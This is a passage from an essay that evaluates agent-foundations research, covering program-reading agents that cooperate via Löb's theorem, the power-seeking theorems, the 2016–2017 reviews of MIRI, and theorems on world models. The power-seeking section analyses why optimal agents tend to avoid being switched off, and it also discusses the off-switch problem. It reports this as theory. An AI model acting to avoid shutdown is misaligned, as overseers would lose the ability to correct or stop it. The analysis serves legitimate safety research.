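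Here f(k) is a length limit that has to grow fast enough with k. For proof systems in which checking a proof takes little computation, growing faster than the logarithm of k is enough. The limit can be this low because a single general proof covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing k down, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. For the two programs, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate and f(k) is k. A billion has only ten digits, so for large k the finished proof easily fits within k characters.

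Critch proves that two programs will cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will, even if the programs aren't copies and have different limits on proof length.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) added a mirror image of FairBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program sounds nicer than FairBot and never exploits anyone. Yet for large k, two copies of it both defect, whereas two FairBots cooperate, because defection is now the self-fulfilling prophecy. One would instead expect from the regress argument that the two copies would find no proof and cooperate.

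Neither theorem specifies how large k must be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem. Trying every string in alphabetical order would take far too long, although Critch and colleagues point out that programs that try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

### How surprised people were

Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question about two bounded FairBots. All of them, like Critch himself, at first answered wrongly or gave an invalid argument, such as that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them. Later he and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss the question in small groups. About 95% expected the searches to run out and the programs to defect.

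These tallies are better than nothing, but they are informal, and the people who made them liked the result. They also don't record what probability anyone gave to cooperation. Someone who is 60% sure of defection and someone who is 99% sure give the same answer, so the 95% who answered wrongly could have been anywhere from mildly to extremely surprised.

The audiences may also have been the wrong people to ask. Barasz and colleagues, who knew Löb's theorem well, write that both outcomes seemed intuitively plausible. They also assumed that a version for bounded programs would hold, since logicians already had bounded variants of Löb's theorem. Critch says he looked for his result partly because Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, believed that something like it should exist. So a specialist would more or less have predicted the 2016 theorem that astonished lecture audiences.

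Some people had philosophical reasons to hope for cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter had argued that perfectly rational players in the same situation should cooperate because they will reason alike and reach the same decision, an idea he called superrationality. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch and Soares worked, presents the program results as a mostly successful translation of his idea into mathematics. Someone convinced by Hofstadter might have correctly guessed that the programs would cooperate, but for a reason unrelated to the proof.

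The best people to ask are probably those who know the existing tools but not the new theorem. For them, much of what is surprising about the result was already present in Löb's theorem. The theory of program-reading agents added a definition to which Löb's theorem applies. That is still an achievement, because game theorists had been studying programs that read each other's code but had only compared the text. The proof is short once one has the right definition, as Spivak said of Stokes' theorem. I would call the result moderately surprising to specialists and very surprising to everyone else. Levine, a mathematician inviting other mathematicians into the field, still calls it "deeply surprising to me" twelve years later, though by then he knew the answer.

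A cleaner piece of evidence comes from an exercise that Critch, Dennis and Russell mark "easy". They describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and ask what it does against a program that always cooperates. Their answer is that both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Löb's theorem refutes this answer. The conditional is true whenever the program doesn't cooperate, so a proof that the program will defect can be turned into a proof of the conditional with little extra work, and a proof of the conditional makes the program defect. Defection is therefore self-fulfilling again, and for large k the program defects against an opponent that always cooperates.

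Here three experts published their expectation four years before the correction, so hindsight cannot have changed it. Their mistake may have been a slip, since they correctly solved harder cases of the same kind in the same paper. Even so, the theory implied an answer that its own developers had missed, which is hard to explain if it only reflected what they had built into it.

Few expectations are published like this, but people can record them on purpose. Before Open Philanthropy reviewed papers from Soares's group in 2016, it asked him to forecast the reactions. For one paper, he assigned 20% to a "bad" reaction from the outside reviewers, 60% to "meh" and 20% to "good". He wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called another paper's result incorrect, but one reviewer then found several problems in that paper's proofs. Researchers could do the same with theorems by publishing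 a conjecture, asking specialists how likely it is to be true, and only then trying to prove it.

### Surprise that comes from the assumptions

An economist who hears only that two selfish players cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma may be astonished, but most of this surprise comes from the unusual assumption that the players can read each other's code. CliqueBot cooperates under the same assumption by comparing its opponent's code with its own, which requires no theory of agency. Critch's audiences, however, knew the assumption before they guessed, so they were surprised by what follows from it.

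A useful check is whether the result still holds when the assumptions change. The programs still cooperate when proofs have a length limit, when they are written in different programming languages, and when there are some differences in the axioms they use. The result also holds with some randomness. If each program cooperates with probability q when it finds a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.95, that is at least 90%.

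Cooperation breaks down if the programs have too little information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the players are back in the ordinary game, where both defect. This would happen, for example, if a program could only test its opponent on a few inputs, and the opponent could tell the tests from the real game.

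### Language models that read each other's code

Early attempts to play the game with real programs were discouraging. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the best entries in a 2013 tournament ignored the opponent's code because analysing it proved too fragile. Language models are much better at reading code, so researchers can now ask what happens when these models write the programs.

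Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict from the code alone whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right in 88% of cases when descriptive class names were removed, and in 84% when all names were replaced with meaningless strings.

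Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with each program receiving its opponent's code as input. After every match the models saw the opposing program and wrote a new one, ten times in all. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The models soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

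This is little evidence about cooperation by Löb's theorem. Tit-for-tat works because the players meet repeatedly, which game theorists have understood for decades, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal proofs. A closer test would have a single round, a proof checker that the programs can call, and opponents written differently enough that comparing texts is useless. Models might then come up with a program like FairBot, although they may only be remembering it from their training data. Such a test could show whether the theorem is useful to anyone who is trying to win.

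### The power-seeking theorems

Nearly everyone expected the conclusion of the power-seeking theorems. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued informally that machines with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. By 2016 Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had written *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. When Alexander Turner and four co-authors, including Critch, published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* in 2021, hardly anyone in the field can have found the title surprising.

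The paper is about an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it some reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more. The power of a state is roughly how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In a simple example of the main argument, the agent can start by going left to state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction, where it chooses B or C and then stays in that state forever. One can think of A as the agent being switched off.

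Suppose the three final states have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Going left is optimal in the two where A gets 3, and going right is optimal in the other four.

The general argument relies on a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any assignment for which left is optimal into one for which right is optimal. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as left. The theorem extends this to larger problems. If the outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then among all rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favour the first action as the second. If switching an agent off leaves it one outcome and staying on leaves it many, most reward functions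 favour staying on.

Critics object that this theorem is about optimal policies, which training doesn't produce. A trained network does whatever training happened to reinforce, which need not be what would earn the most reward. The word "most" is a problem too, because it counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and training may heavily favour some goals over their rearranged versions.

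Turner now largely agrees with the critics. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it, and that this does not by itself make the network seek reward. He has since written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the 2021 paper, because it may mislead people into treating optimal policies as a practical guide to what training produces. He objects to what readers infer from the proofs, which are correct as far as anyone knows.

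### When an expected conclusion still counts

A theorem that only confirms what everyone believed is weak evidence that a theory is fruitful. Researchers could have tried another definition of power if the first had not given the expected result, and they could have done the same with a barren theory.

But a proof also shows where the conclusion fails, and people may not have expected that part. In the example, suppose the agent is impatient, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, and suppose the junction pays nothing. Going right now costs a step, and it is better only if

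γ · (the larger of the rewards at B and C) > the reward at A.

With γ = 0.9 this holds for four of the six assignments, as before. With γ = 0.5 it holds for only two, so being switched off is now better under most of the assignments. The informal argument that all sorts of goals require keeping one's options open can't be used to work out at what value of γ this reversal happens.

The symmetry can also fail. If designers only use rewards that make A at least as good as B and C, going left is always optimal. Swapping the rewards of A and B would generally give a reward function that the designers don't use, so the counting argument no longer applies. Someone who wants a machine to accept being switched off can learn from this which assumption to break.

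Duclaux and colleagues provide a similar example from the theory of program-reading agents. Critch, Dennis and Russell had conjectured that FairBot defects against its mirror image and that the mirror image cooperates. Their argument from symmetry was not valid because their proof system did not treat the words "cooperate" and "defect" alike. Duclaux and colleagues built a system in which one can exchange the two words throughout any proof without changing its length. In that system the two programs must choose opposite actions, and since no opponent can exploit FairBot, it must be the one that defects. This computer-checked proof gave the expected answer and identified a condition under which the symmetry argument works.

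Work on an expected theorem can also reveal that an assumption was unnecessary. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a more general version of the theorem that doesn't require optimal policies. It requires only that changing the agent's goal or some other setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to the other, and that more of these changes redirect it towards the larger set than away from it. Few readers of a paper with "optimal policies" in its title would have guessed that optimality mattered so little. This version addresses the objection about optimality, but to apply it to a trained network, someone would still have to say which settings training can vary and whether training is about as likely to produce one setting as another.

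## Adoption and judgement by outside researchers

People who develop a theory have already spent years on it, so their approval is weak evidence that it is fruitful. Outsiders' opinions are more informative, because outsiders could easily have worked on something else. But outsiders can respond to a theory in very different ways, and a claim that it is "catching on" could refer to any of them.

Citing a theory takes almost no effort, and an author may do it to show that she knows the literature, to borrow a slogan or to disagree. Someone who cites the power-seeking theorems only for the claim that AI systems will seek power has not used the theorems. Turner's regrets about his 2021 paper concern readers like this. Praise takes a little more commitment, since it puts the speaker's reputation at stake, but it may rest on an afternoon's reading. Funders commit money, but they may be paying for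 talented people or for a small chance of a huge success, and may expect the theory itself to fail.

A researcher uses a theory of agency if her own results depend on its definitions. She loses months of work if the definitions are bad, so she has a reason to check them, and she will run into problems that a reader would never notice. Researchers can cite, praise and fund a barren theory for years, but they are less likely to keep using it, because they need results that people who don't work on the theory value. Use should therefore be stronger evidence of fruitfulness than citation, praise or funding.

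This holds only if the users are independent. A founder's student needs the theory to succeed, as does an employee whose salary depends on it. Users should also be independent of each other, since five people who took up a theory at the same workshop are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Even independent users can follow a fashion. Claude Shannon warned against a fashion for his own information theory, and catastrophe theory had many users before its reputation collapsed.

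Most young theories have few or no independent users, so people evaluating them often ask outsiders to read the work. These reviewers praise or criticize the work but don't use it. The most thorough review of this kind in agent foundations took place in 2016.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was deciding how much to give to MIRI, the nonprofit that developed logical induction. It found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess, because it often falls between academic subfields and few people have the background to judge it. So it asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It also asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, which would show what an additional employee might contribute. Older papers might also have involved Paul Christiano, who was by then an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

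Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Two advisers and one or two external reviewers read each of the four papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential and not yet written up. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, and both wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a full day to compare impressions.

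According to an email that Soares reproduces, Open Philanthropy wanted the external reviewers to judge whether the arguments were reasonable and whether the results were novel, difficult and significant for their subject. It wanted the advisers to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like these would reduce the risks from AI.

The table compares Soares's advance forecasts of a "good" reaction with what the external reviewers wrote.

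| Subject of the work | External reviews | Forecast of "good" | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that can reason about itself | 1 | 10% | Impressive work that few computer scientists could do |
| Estimates for problems too costly to compute exactly | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| Probabilities that respect logical relations | 2 | 20% | One reviewer unexcited by the problem, the other "not extremely impressed" |
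| Learning from outcomes that arrive late | 2 | 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proofs, the other found little that was new |
| Logical induction | 0 | none | No external review |

(The reviews in the table add up to seven, although Open Philanthropy counts eight external reviewers. It does not explain the difference.)

Open Philanthropy found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the paper on the theorem prover as a notable exception. According to its summary, its advisers thought that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce as much in one to three years, and that a supervised student would be substantially faster.

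This comparison covers only the reviewed results, not everything MIRI did in that time, and the selection favoured recent recruits. But MIRI had picked these results as some of its best, and the comparison looks very bad for an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015.

The reviewer who found the theorem prover paper technically impressive also pointed out that it contained no case study, although its motivation was programs that update themselves, and that nobody could yet tell how widely the methods would apply in practice. An outsider can therefore be sure that a result was hard to obtain without knowing whether it will be fruitful.

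Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of its reservations about the research. Most of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the reviewed results. MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, it brought people into a neglected field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought that its own assessment might be wrong. It wrote that it remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's technical work despite a great deal of effort to understand the case for it, so the grant was not an endorsement of the theories.

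### A test that the founders expected to fail

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, MIRI forecast that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares's own email is less sweeping and gives probabilities for each paper, with reasons. For example, he expected most reviewers of the paper on logical relations to find the mathematics correct but to wonder whether it had been hard and what problem it was meant to solve.

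Soares's forecast was about right in total. His probabilities imply 0.10 + 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.16 "good" reactions among seven reviews, and reviewers clearly praised one paper and disagreed about another. He was less successful at predicting which paper they would like. He had given their clear favourite a 10% chance because he thought most readers would not understand it. He gave a 40% or higher chance of a "good" reaction to a paper that was not among the five, about how agents can learn to predict each other when each is as complicated as the other. The review therefore did not include the paper he thought most likely to impress outsiders.

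Reviewers' praise and criticism would not be evidence if reviewers were as likely to be impressed by a barren theory as by a fruitful one. But reviewers who are "relatively unlikely to be impressed" may still be impressed more often by fruitful theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory in five is fruitful, and that a reviewer is impressed by 20% of fruitful theories and 5% of barren ones. An enthusiastic review then raises the probability that a theory is fruitful from 20% to 50%, while a lukewarm one lowers it only to about 17%.

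On these numbers, MIRI could reasonably ask people not to make much of a single lukewarm review, but several are harder to dismiss. If seven reviewers were lukewarm and their opinions were independent, the probability would fall to about 7%. Computer science professors share training and, to some extent, taste, so their opinions are not fully independent, and the true figure should lie between 7% and 17%.

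The founders of a fruitless theory can also say, and may sincerely believe, that outsiders would need years to appreciate it, so the claim isn't evidence either way. Soares's reply includes a partial answer from the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about what would be evidence. Yudkowsky expected that the techniques that eventually matter for safe AI would have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that". He regarded complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject.

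If he is right, it was a mistake to ask reviewers how hard the results were, because a good concept for safe design might look as trivial in retrospect as Stokes' theorem. But many worthless ideas can also be explained in three paragraphs, so simplicity can't be the test either.

Yudkowsky illustrates progress with the example of an AI system that has an off switch. At first, people may only joke that whoever holds the switch could be in danger. Later they realise that nobody yet knows how to build an agent that doesn't mind whether anyone presses it. Yudkowsky thought most of the benefit came from posing such problems so clearly that future graduate students would see they were unsolved, even if the first proposed solution failed. This implies that good work in the field should spread to outsiders, and one can check whether it does.

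The reviews were useful for more than their verdicts. After one reviewer found gaps in the proofs about late outcomes, Soares conceded that the argument was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Reviewers also made mistakes. The same reviewer asked why the paper did not simply use a standard forecasting method, and Soares pointed out that it contains an example designed to make that method fail.

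Soares agreed with the external reviewers that the result about late outcomes did not add much to what people already knew. He valued it for its connection with the paper on logical relations, because the two together had led to logical induction. The reviewers saw these two papers separately and had no access to the result that combined them. Their low marks for the individual papers were therefore poor evidence about the combined work, and anyone who reviews a young theory paper by paper runs the same risk of undervaluing it.

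Much of the remaining disagreement was about the direction of the research. One adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrected a popular learning algorithm's known tendency to overestimate how good situations were, and also improved the performance of deep networks. Soares accepted this as good research but expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He wanted to pick "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning important problems that others neglect because they don't suit the usual methods. On this plan, an expert may misjudge the importance of a result even after correctly judging it to be easy.

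A judge who understands such work well is also unlikely to be an outsider. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and was usually the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy took this as a hint that a deeper understanding might lead to a more favorable opinion. But Christiano had co-written the 2014 paper on program-reading agents, so his opinion was less independent than that of a professor who had never heard of MIRI.

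### One enthusiastic review

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI more thoroughly two years later, but it changed its mind sooner. In 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for giving MIRI a large grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it does not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also thought highly of them. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large sum would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

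On the invented numbers above, one enthusiastic review has a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise the probability of fruitfulness from 20% to 50%, assuming the funder asked only one person. The evidence is weaker if the funder asked twelve people and we hear only that at least one was enthusiastic. If their opinions are independent, this would happen with 93% of fruitful theories and 46% of unfruitful ones, so the ratio falls to about 2 and the probability rises to only about one third.

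The external reviewers of 2016 had judged other papers, so the 2017 review should not be counted as one success after twelve failures. Still, Open Philanthropy does not report how many people it asked about logical induction. The reviewer's interest in AI safety made a careful reading more likely, but it also makes the reviewer less of an outsider. The reviewer was also excited about the work, which is different from using it.

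Open Philanthropy would not normally have made such a grant because of one review, and the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. But it now saw a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can consistently believe this while expecting the research to fail. The annual amount had risen by a factor of two and a half, but this does not show that Open Philanthropy now thought the theories two and a half times as likely to be fruitful.

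Funding can be a sign that a theory lacks users. One of Open Philanthropy's arguments for funding MIRI in 2016 was that MIRI's work would attract less money from traditional sources than most other research Open Philanthropy could support, so a grant would make more difference. That argument would have been weaker if mainstream computer scientists had taken up MIRI's theories.

### Dewey's argument from missing advocates

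Also in 2017, Dewey set out why he was still doubtful about what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which includes logical induction and the theory of agents that reason about themselves. One of his reasons was that such work had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. (Another was that he doubted it would apply to the systems people were likely to build.)

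He thought the lack of advocates made the work less likely to be good basic science, because he would expect a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognise good basic science even if it was not to their taste. He also thought it made the work less likely to apply to systems like those of the time, because researchers working on such systems would have found applicable work more interesting.

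MIRI's supporters could reply that researchers ignored the work for social reasons. MIRI was not a university, and it explained the purpose of its papers in an unfamiliar way. Dewey accepted that this explained some of the silence but argued that it could not explain most of it. The reviewers had usually described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised the paper on the theorem prover. He would have expected prejudiced reviewers to reject the work more crudely and uniformly. He had also talked at length with the technical advisers, who took the risks from AI seriously and whose doubts seemed to come from technical judgement.

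In his best argument, he compares outside interest in different topics from the same group. AI researchers had taken an interest in other problems that MIRI had helped to raise, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers, had made aligning AI systems with human values a central theme of his work. If outsiders had ignored everything from MIRI, its reputation might have been the reason. But they took up some topics and left others, even though MIRI's reputation was the same for all of them.

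This also partly tests Yudkowsky's prediction. The off switch was one of the topics that spread, as he expected of a clearly posed problem. The formal theories of reasoning did not spread in the same way, although some also have simple definitions. One could object that value specification just fitted the methods machine learning researchers already had. Their interest would then show which problems are convenient for them, not necessarily which are important.

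Dewey himself supplied a counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was a significant step forward in philosophy, but it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected for such good work. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication, an explanation he had mostly rejected for agent design.

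This is consistent, because Dewey had other evidence about decision theory. He relied mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, and he gave their views more weight than the wider profession's lack of response. He also knew of no good objections to the work, and he gave a little weight to his own opinion. For agent design, the people who had studied the papers closely were mostly sceptical.

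But the counterexample weakens the argument from missing advocates. If work as good as he thought the decision theory was can go without advocates, then fruitful theories commonly lack them, and the likelihood ratio for their absence must be closer to 1 than it first appears. Most of the evidence then comes from the careful readers, but there were only a handful in each field, and we know what the philosophers thought only from Dewey's report.

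Logical induction was about a year old when Dewey wrote, so hardly anyone had had time to build on it. Philosophers were slow to take up the decision theory, but in 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of it by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Dewey admitted that he did not know how many advocates it would take to change his mind, and that much would depend on who they were and why they were interested. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of this research, partly because few others would.

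### MIRI's retreat

By 2026 the theories had lost their main institutional home. MIRI announced in 2024 that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It turned to communication and policy, and now describes alignment research as "a fairly small part of our activities".

The newsletter *MIRI updates* reported that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would part ways with MIRI at the end of June 2024 and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the process that led to this decision, and then applied for grants and looked for a job. By August he had no funding but had decided to mostly stop worrying about it and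 get back to his research.

A shortage of money doesn't fully explain MIRI's decision, since its reserves covered about two years of spending, according to a summary of *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). MIRI also had every reason to want its long investment to pay off, so its retreat is bad news for anyone who hoped that these theories would soon help to design safe AI systems. The retreat is much weaker evidence about their value for mathematics, because MIRI's complaint was about speed, and almost any mathematician would count a theory as a success even if it bore fruit only in 2050, which would be too late for MIRI.

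The researchers who carried on without a salary also made a sacrifice for their belief in the work, but they had helped to create the theories, so their persistence can't count as adoption. Much of the activity since then can't count either. The topic page *Agent Foundations* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, lists new posts throughout 2025. They include a paper on learning by Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on estimates was among the results reviewed in 2016, and a post on which types of systems might be useful for agent foundations. The field is clearly active, but these posts are poor evidence of adoption by outsiders because they appear on a forum where the field's own members meet.

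Some people at MIRI still think the research was a success. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had been home runs and how MIRI could tell. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the broader field of AI. This is the kind of adoption that would matter if the claim is true, but the employee named no outside researcher who relied on the ideas, and being foundational to "discussions" could mean little more than supplying a shared vocabulary.

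### Who else uses the theories

Journals and conferences have accepted some of the work. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of Critch's theorem about bounded programs in 2019, and the power-seeking theorems appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Acceptance means a few referees found a paper sound and interesting enough to publish, which is roughly as informative as a good review. A paper can be accepted without anyone later using its theorems.

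Of the four theories, the one about program-reading agents has probably spread furthest beyond its founders. Russell wrote the 2022 paper with Critch and Michael Dennis, but a paper written with a founder is only partly independent. The 2026 work by Duclaux, Formenti and their colleagues is better evidence, whatever their ties to the field, because they worked closely enough with the definitions to find a mistake in the 2022 answers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work is a more doubtful case because their experiments did not depend on FairBot or Löb's theorem. Levine recommends the theorem to other mathematicians, but his recommendation would show that it is fruitful only if one of them used it to prove something.

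Outside researchers have done less with logical induction. Kosoy extended it in 2017, but MIRI already counted Kosoy's work among its own results. The 2023 paper on decisions is more encouraging, because two of its three authors, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, worked at Carnegie Mellon University. The third, Demski, was then on MIRI's team. The three discarded the market, so an outsider who adopts their theory will be using only part of logical induction.

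None of these papers describes an engineer using one of the theories to design or check a real system. Independent use therefore provides almost no evidence of the theories' value for safe design, and a little evidence of their value for mathematics.

Unlike the other results, the world-model theorems come partly from researchers at Google DeepMind, which trains some of the largest neural networks in the world. The company's funding for this work is limited as evidence, as funding usually is, because the company may be risking little money. But these researchers have colleagues who train agents and can test whether those agents do what the theorems imply.

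## Predictions tested on trained neural networks

Experiments can test whether trained networks meet the conditions of a theorem about agents, or come close enough for its conclusion to hold anyway. To run such a test, researchers have to decide what in the network counts as its goal, its belief or its model of the world. The experiments can't refute a correct theorem, because it has the form "if a system meets these conditions, it has this property", and a network without the property doesn't meet the conditions.

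These decisions leave a lot of room for adjusting a prediction to the data, so researchers should fix them before looking at the results. They should also be able to describe in advance a result they would accept as a failure. The prediction has to follow from the theory, because the theory deserves no credit for a guess that anyone familiar with neural networks would have made. The prediction also has to differ from what people would expect from rival accounts.

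If rival theories predict the same result, unfruitful theories will pass the test almost as often as fruitful ones, so passing is as weak a sign of fruitfulness as a long list of machine-checked theorems. Passing is much stronger evidence when rival theories predict a different result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory in five is fruitful, meaning that it helps to explain trained networks, and that 90% of fruitful theories pass such a test but only 10% of the others do. Passing then raises the probability that a theory is fruitful from 20% to 69%.

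The power-seeking theorems yield predictions that can be tested on trained neural networks only when combined with a claim about which goals training tends to produce. Three other lines of work have made more progress.

### What an agent with many goals must know

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of it. Many later "model-free" systems seem to support his view, since they learn which actions are rewarded without being built to predict the effects of those actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a system can become good at many different tasks without any knowledge of how its surroundings work.

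The environment has finitely many states. The agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A world model approximates these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and the number of steps is its depth. A goal can also be several sequences joined with "or".

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or whether it has consistent preferences.

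Richens and colleagues then show how to work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a button opens a door with probability p. We give the agent a goal that involves pressing the button ten times. To succeed, the door must open at most k times if the agent's first action is a, or more than k times if its first action is b. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it should pick the action that matches the more likely outcome.

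If p is 70%, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore starts with b when k is six or less, and with a when k is seven or more. An observer who sees the switch at seven estimates p as (7 − ½)/10, or 65%. With more presses, the estimate becomes finer. The observer only has to see the first action for each k, so nobody needs to press the button.

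An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two outcomes are close to equally likely. Elsewhere the wrong choice would cost it more than its failure rate allows. This gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. If the agent can handle goals of depth 401, the bound falls to 3.7 points. For a rare event with p = 0.01 and n = 101, the bound is about 1.5 points, which is larger than p, so the agent may not need to know that the event can happen.

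Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state needs no world model. It only has to know which action is best for each goal. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be best whatever those effects were, so an observer could learn nothing about the probabilities of those effects from the agent's choices. This result is useful for testing because it identifies agents for which the main conclusion fails.

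### An older theorem with a similar slogan

In 1970, 55 years earlier, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what sounds like the same discovery. Their good regulator theorem is usually summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved much less than this. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way instead of at random. Conant and Ashby call this fixed response a model. But the response could be the same in every state, so a boiler controller that always opens the same valve would count as a model of the boiler, although nobody could use it to predict anything about the boiler.

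The newer theorem uses "model" in a stricter sense, since someone who extracts the probabilities can use them to simulate the environment. One can also test the claim by comparing the extracted probabilities with the true ones, whereas the older definition provides nothing to compare.

The newer theorem implies only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan. An enormous table listing the best first action for every goal would contain the same information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes the related point that Brooks's argument does not rule out successful systems relying on implicit models. Brooks and the theorem may therefore both be right, which makes it harder to find an experiment that would decide between them.

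### The first experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. At goal depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's worst-case assumption. The extraction still worked when the agents did well on average, and the average error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth, like the theorem's bound. These results are encouraging because real agents will also fail at some goals.

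But these agents were model-based, and the paper describes no neural network. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with those estimates. The extraction procedure used only the agent's choices, but those choices were always based on a model. The experiment therefore tests the procedure and the effect of relaxing the assumption, but it can't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

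The numbers fit this reading. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600, so asking about much deeper goals hardly helped. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates, which were based on a limited number of steps.

### How much competence the theorem needs

Applying the theorem to a trained network requires showing that the network is competent enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can meet this requirement for arbitrarily deep goals if it chooses its actions by a fixed rule from the current state and the goal. However high the permitted failure rate, the agent will exceed it on some deep enough goal. For example, an agent that does each step 99% as well as the best agent will do less than half as well as the best agent on a goal with 69 steps, if the steps are independent.

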